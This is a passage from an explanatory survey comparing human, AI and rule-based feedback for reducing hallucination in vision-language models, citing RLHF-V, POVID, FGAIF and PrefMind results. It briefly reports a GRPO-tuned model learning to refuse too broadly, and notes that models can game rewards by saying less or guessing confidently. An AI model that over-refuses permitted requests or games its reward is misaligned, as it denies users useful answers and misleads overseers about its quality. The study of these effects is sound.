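The score counts false claims and gives no credit for true ones, so an answer that mentions only the motorcycle would also score 0. To counter this, the team dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until the average difference in length was less than one word. This removes the simplest reward for saying less, but an answer of the same length can still contain fewer facts.

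Four rounds of this training, with the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT as the judge, made the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 more accurate. People checked its answers to the 146 prompts in the RLHF-V evaluation and found that the share with an error fell from 67.1 to 44.5 percent. The judge made errors in 53.4 percent of its own answers to these prompts, so the tuned model was more accurate than its judge.

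A fallible model can serve as a judge because checking a claim is easier than writing a description without mistakes, a reason Jing and Du (2024) also give in *FGAIF*. When Yu and colleagues had the judge check claims, people agreed with 96.7 percent of its preference pairs, counting ties as agreement. When the judge gave each answer one overall score, agreement fell to 66.7 percent by the same count. After training on the overall scores, 53.1 percent of the model's descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the image, almost the same as the 54.5 percent before training.

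Taking both answers from one model also helps, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose two answers make ten claims each, one answer contains a single false claim, and the judge assesses 90 percent of claims correctly. If the answers share no claims and the judge's mistakes are independent, the better answer wins 79 percent of the pairs that are not tied. If they share nine claims, the judge's mistakes on those claims cancel out, and the better answer wins 99 percent of the untied pairs.

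### Mistakes added on purpose

A developer can take a good answer and make a worse version of it, so nobody has to compare the two. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) used this method, which they call POVID, on 17,000 answers from LLaVA's training data. GPT-4V rewrote each answer to include plausible errors, such as wrong relations, wrong colours or extra objects that often appear with those in the image. In one example, it added fishing poles to a description of two men in a boat.

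The model being tuned produces a second kind of bad answer. During training, the team added noise to the picture and recorded the model's most probable word at each position, given the preceding words of the good answer. With a noisy picture of a knife and a plate, for example, the model may continue "a knife and" with "fork", because "knife" and "fork" often appear together.

Let $\Delta$ be the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one. With $y_w$ for the good answer, $y_t$ for the answer with inserted errors and $y_n$ for the one from the noisy picture $v_n$, the loss is

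$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha\,\Delta(y_w \mid v) - \beta_1\,\Delta(y_t \mid v) - \beta_2\,\Delta(y_n \mid v_n)\right)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each part. Training thus also makes "fork" less probable when the picture is hard to see.

The label is reliable only if the original answer is correct, and some of LLaVA's training answers contain hallucinations. If the original answer includes a false detail and GPT-4V changes something else, the false detail remains in both versions, so the preference label doesn't mark it as wrong.

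### The same model with different feedback

Zhou and colleagues also tuned LLaVA 1.5 with DPO on several existing datasets, and their results are one of the more useful comparisons of human and AI feedback. The sizes in the table come from Li and colleagues. Higher scores are better on POPE and LLaVA-Bench.

| Feedback | Size of dataset | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | POPE | LLaVA-Bench |
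|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.8 | 85.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4V's ratings (VLFeedback) | 82,400 | 56.3 | 83.7 | 62.1 |
| Human comparisons (LLaVA-RLHF) | 10,000 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 63.7 |
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | 1,400 | 44.6 | 86.2 | 65.4 |
| Inserted errors and noisy pictures (POVID) | 17,200 | 31.8 | 86.9 | 68.7 |

Judgements of whole answers reduced hallucination by similar amounts whether they came from people or GPT-4V. Human corrections worked better than either, with far fewer examples, and POVID, which inserts errors into answers, worked best. With both corrections and inserted errors, the two answers in a pair differ mainly in the mistake. That may matter more than whether a person or a model supplied the feedback.

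POVID did not keep its lead in Yu and colleagues' test with human judges. It made errors in 67.8 percent of its 146 answers, which was one more faulty answer than untuned LLaVA 1.5 gave. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' automatic measure covers only descriptions that mention objects missing from the image. The human judges could mark any error, and two thirds of the prompts in their test were short questions. But a developer who relied on that automatic measure would have overestimated the improvement.

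*FGAIF* offers a second comparison. ChatGPT split answers into facts about objects, attributes and relations, and LLaVA 1.5 checked each fact against the picture. Jing and Du trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and used PPO to tune the same kind of seven-billion-parameter model as LLaVA-RLHF. They also tried a single reward model, trained on AI feedback, that scored the whole answer.

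| Version | MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers (%) | Captions with an absent object (%) | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 67 | 7.0 | 81.0 |
| Human feedback (LLaVA-RLHF) | 68 | 7.0 | 81.5 |
| AI feedback, one reward per answer | 60 | 7.0 | 81.4 |
| AI feedback, three rewards for each part of a sentence | 36 | 6.2 | 83.4 |

Replacing human feedback with a single AI reward lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by eight points, and more detailed AI feedback lowered it by another 24. The large drop appears only on this 96-question test, which GPT-4 grades without access to the images. The share of captions that mention an object missing from the image hardly changed.

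Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, found a similar benefit from detailed feedback, but with a drawback. GPT-4 and GPT-4V marked faulty sentences in a small set of answers, and the team trained an open model to find such errors. LLaVA then rewrote the faulty answers, and the original and rewritten versions formed pairs for DPO. On LLaVA 1.5, this cut the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image from 46.3 to 5.3 percent. Ordinary GPT-4V feedback on whole answers cut it only to 17.0 percent.

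Coverage on AMBER, however, fell from 51.0 to 47.3 percent with the detailed feedback and rose to 53.6 percent with the ordinary feedback, so part of the improvement must come from mentioning less. Finding the errors was still essential, because when LLaVA rewrote the answers without being told what was wrong, 42.1 percent of the tuned model's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image.

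#### Human corrections against AI feedback

Two experiments compare RLHF-V's human corrections with AI feedback. Li and colleagues tuned Qwen-VL-Chat on 1,400 of the human corrections and, separately, on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback, which uses GPT-4V's ratings. Training on the corrections reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on two tests of broader ability. Training on GPT-4V's ratings improved perception and left the MMHal-Bench score about the same. The difference in prompts may explain much of this, since RLHF-V concentrates on hallucination while VLFeedback covers many tasks.

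Yu and colleagues compared human and AI feedback using the prompts from RLHF-V. LLaVA 1.5 mentioned absent objects in 28.5 percent of its descriptions after training on the human corrections and in 10.1 percent after training on AI feedback about its own answers. But the human annotators had corrected other models' answers, which contained different mistakes from LLaVA's.

A third version kept the AI-feedback method but replaced the preferred answers with the human-written ones, and the rate rose from 10.1 to 25.7 percent. This increase accounts for most of the gap between human and AI feedback, even though the human-written answers were more accurate. AI feedback's advantage came mainly from training on LLaVA's own answers, which people could have judged too.

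The cleanest way to measure what people add would be to have people and a model judge the same answers, then train one copy of a vision-language model on each set of judgements. None of these experiments did this. Li and colleagues had both kinds of judgement for their 200 pairs, but 200 is probably too few for training.

### What the judge passes on

Random mistakes by a judge weaken the training signal, while systematic mistakes change what the model learns. In Jing and Du's results, the original seven-billion-parameter LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.2 percent of POPE's questions about objects, half of which were absent. If it judged separate claims, it would accept almost every invented object. Asking it more questions would not help, because it would make the same mistake each time.

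A judge also can't correct an error if it lacks the relevant knowledge. If it misidentifies the hornet moth as a hornet, it will reject the correct name, as most human raters would. Splitting the answer into claims doesn't help here, because the name is already a single claim.

This limit is clearest when a model judges its own answers. Yu and colleagues had OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, check claims in its own answers. After the model was tuned on these judgements, people found errors in 35.6 percent of its answers, down from 52.7 percent. The training added no new information about the pictures, so the model must already have been able to recognise many of its own mistakes. But this method can't teach the model a fact that it gets wrong both when it writes and when it checks.

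Coverage can also vary by type of error. Xiao and colleagues' method improved answers about the existence and number of objects more than answers about actions and relations. They think this is because their training pairs contained few errors about relations, and because such errors are harder to fix.

AI feedback may also reflect human preferences indirectly. VLFeedback's pool of models includes two versions of LLaVA-RLHF, which learned from human comparisons. "Without human annotation" therefore means only that people supplied no labels at this stage, and human preferences may still have influenced the answers.

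### People miss errors too

Human judgements are imperfect. A long description can contain dozens of facts, and a rater comparing two descriptions may overlook a wrong colour in the background. A model can check every claim separately without fatigue. Yu and colleagues collected model feedback for four rounds of 4,000 prompts in about 48 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

Model judgements are also much cheaper. Xiao and colleagues estimate that 16,000 preference pairs would cost $4,800 with people, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $600 with their own method. They assume that people spend at least 20 seconds on each pair. Careful checking takes far longer. Annotators for MM-RLHF averaged more than eight minutes on questions with long answers, so the real difference in cost may be larger.

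This is a strong argument for using models to check visible details. It is harder to show that they find errors people miss, because the agreement figures are calculated as if people's verdicts were correct. If a model flagged a real error that the raters had overlooked, its agreement score would fall. A better test would insert known errors into accurate descriptions, as POVID does, and compare how many of those errors people and models each find.

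Developers can combine human and AI feedback. When Yu and colleagues added RLHF-V's human corrections to their AI feedback, hallucination fell further. People could correct the kinds of error that the AI judge often misses and leave routine claims for it to check.

PrefMind, the method introduced in *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), combines human and AI feedback. It trains a generator and a critic on 39,369 pairs of answers with human preference labels. Both models must first identify the answer people preferred. If they do, the generator tries to improve on that answer, and the critic decides whether it has succeeded. Human labels therefore control which cases the critic may reward, although no person judges the new answer.

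Human labels alone do not ensure a good result. Zou and colleagues trained copies of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on the same pairs with several methods. On SIUO, a test of risks that arise from a picture and text together, GRPO raised the safety score from 43.7 to 70.7 but cut the score for effective answers from 92.2 to 24.0. The researchers suspect that the model learned to refuse too broadly. PrefMind raised safety only to 50.3 but kept effectiveness at 89.2. These figures also depend on a model, because GPT-4.1 scored the answers on benchmarks that needed a judge.

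### Rewards from known answers

A verifiable reward doesn't need a judge's opinion. *Visual-RFT* (2025) uses such rewards for visual tasks, as does *Perception-R1*. For a multiple-choice question, a program compares the model's choice with the stored answer. For the position of an object, it can compare the model's box with the correct one:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{total area covered by the two boxes}}$$

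If both boxes are 10 units wide and 10 units high, and the model's box is 2 units too far to the right, they overlap by 80 square units and together cover 120. The reward is 80/120, or about 0.67, regardless of how confident or well written the rest of the answer is.

Verifiable rewards still need a source for the correct answer, which may be a person who drew the correct box or named the moth. A program can then use one expert label to score any number of attempts, whereas an ordinary preference covers only the two answers the rater compared. Verifiable rewards are therefore attractive for expert knowledge, as long as a program can check the answer.

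Much useful feedback does not have to come from people. A program can check whether a picture shows four tigers, but it is much harder to write a rule for whether a caption explains the scene well or whether a wedding picture follows local custom. Rewarding a correct count also does nothing to prevent false statements about the background.

Rules can encourage guessing as well. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I can't tell" earn 0, a guess is never worse than an admission. The blurred café menu would again teach the model to give a confident name. A penalty of $w$ for a wrong answer changes this. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for guessing is

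$$p - (1-p)\,w$$

which is positive only if $p > w/(1+w)$. With a penalty of 1, a model would gain from answering only when it had more than an even chance of being right.

The AI-feedback experiments above did not include a version of the same model trained only on verifiable rewards, so their scores can't show whether AI feedback works better than verifiable rewards.

### Human judgement before pretraining

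People's judgements can also influence which examples a model learns from. *Filter and Align* (2023) trains a reward model on human judgements of image–text pairs and uses it to select pretraining data. The judgements still come from people, but the reward model extends them to far more pairs than people could review.

The choice of pretraining data affects which associations a model forms at all, while feedback tuning mostly makes some of its existing answers more probable. For example, removing a picture of an empty motorcycle whose caption is about its rider prevents the model from learning from that false example.

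The filter can also discard correct captions that the raters don't know enough to recognize as correct, such as those that name the hornet moth. The model might then never connect the name with the insect, and later feedback would have little knowledge to reinforce.

### Feedback in released models

It is difficult to tell from a released model how much of its behaviour comes from human feedback. Qwen2.5-VL was trained with DPO and Z-Image was tuned against a reward, but preference pairs and rewards can come from people, models or rules. The share of feedback from each source matters, and so does the order of training. A thousand human corrections may have little effect when mixed into a million AI-labelled pairs, but a large effect if the model trains on them last.

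Other researchers cannot always tell even the source of the feedback used to train a proprietary model. In their main comparison, Yu and colleagues list the source for most tuned models as human, GPT-4V or a rule, but list it as "unknown" for GPT-4V itself.

Researchers can run a before-and-after test if they have access to the model from before feedback tuning. Yu and colleagues could start from a version of OmniLMM without human feedback tuning. PrefMind starts from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-VL, so its results measure only the effect of the training that Zou and colleagues added, not the effect of Alibaba's earlier tuning.

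Even with both versions of the model, an outsider could measure only the combined effect of everything the developer did between them. To measure the effect of each feedback source, the outsider would also need the developer to publish the feedback data, or to train copies of the earlier version on each source and release the results.
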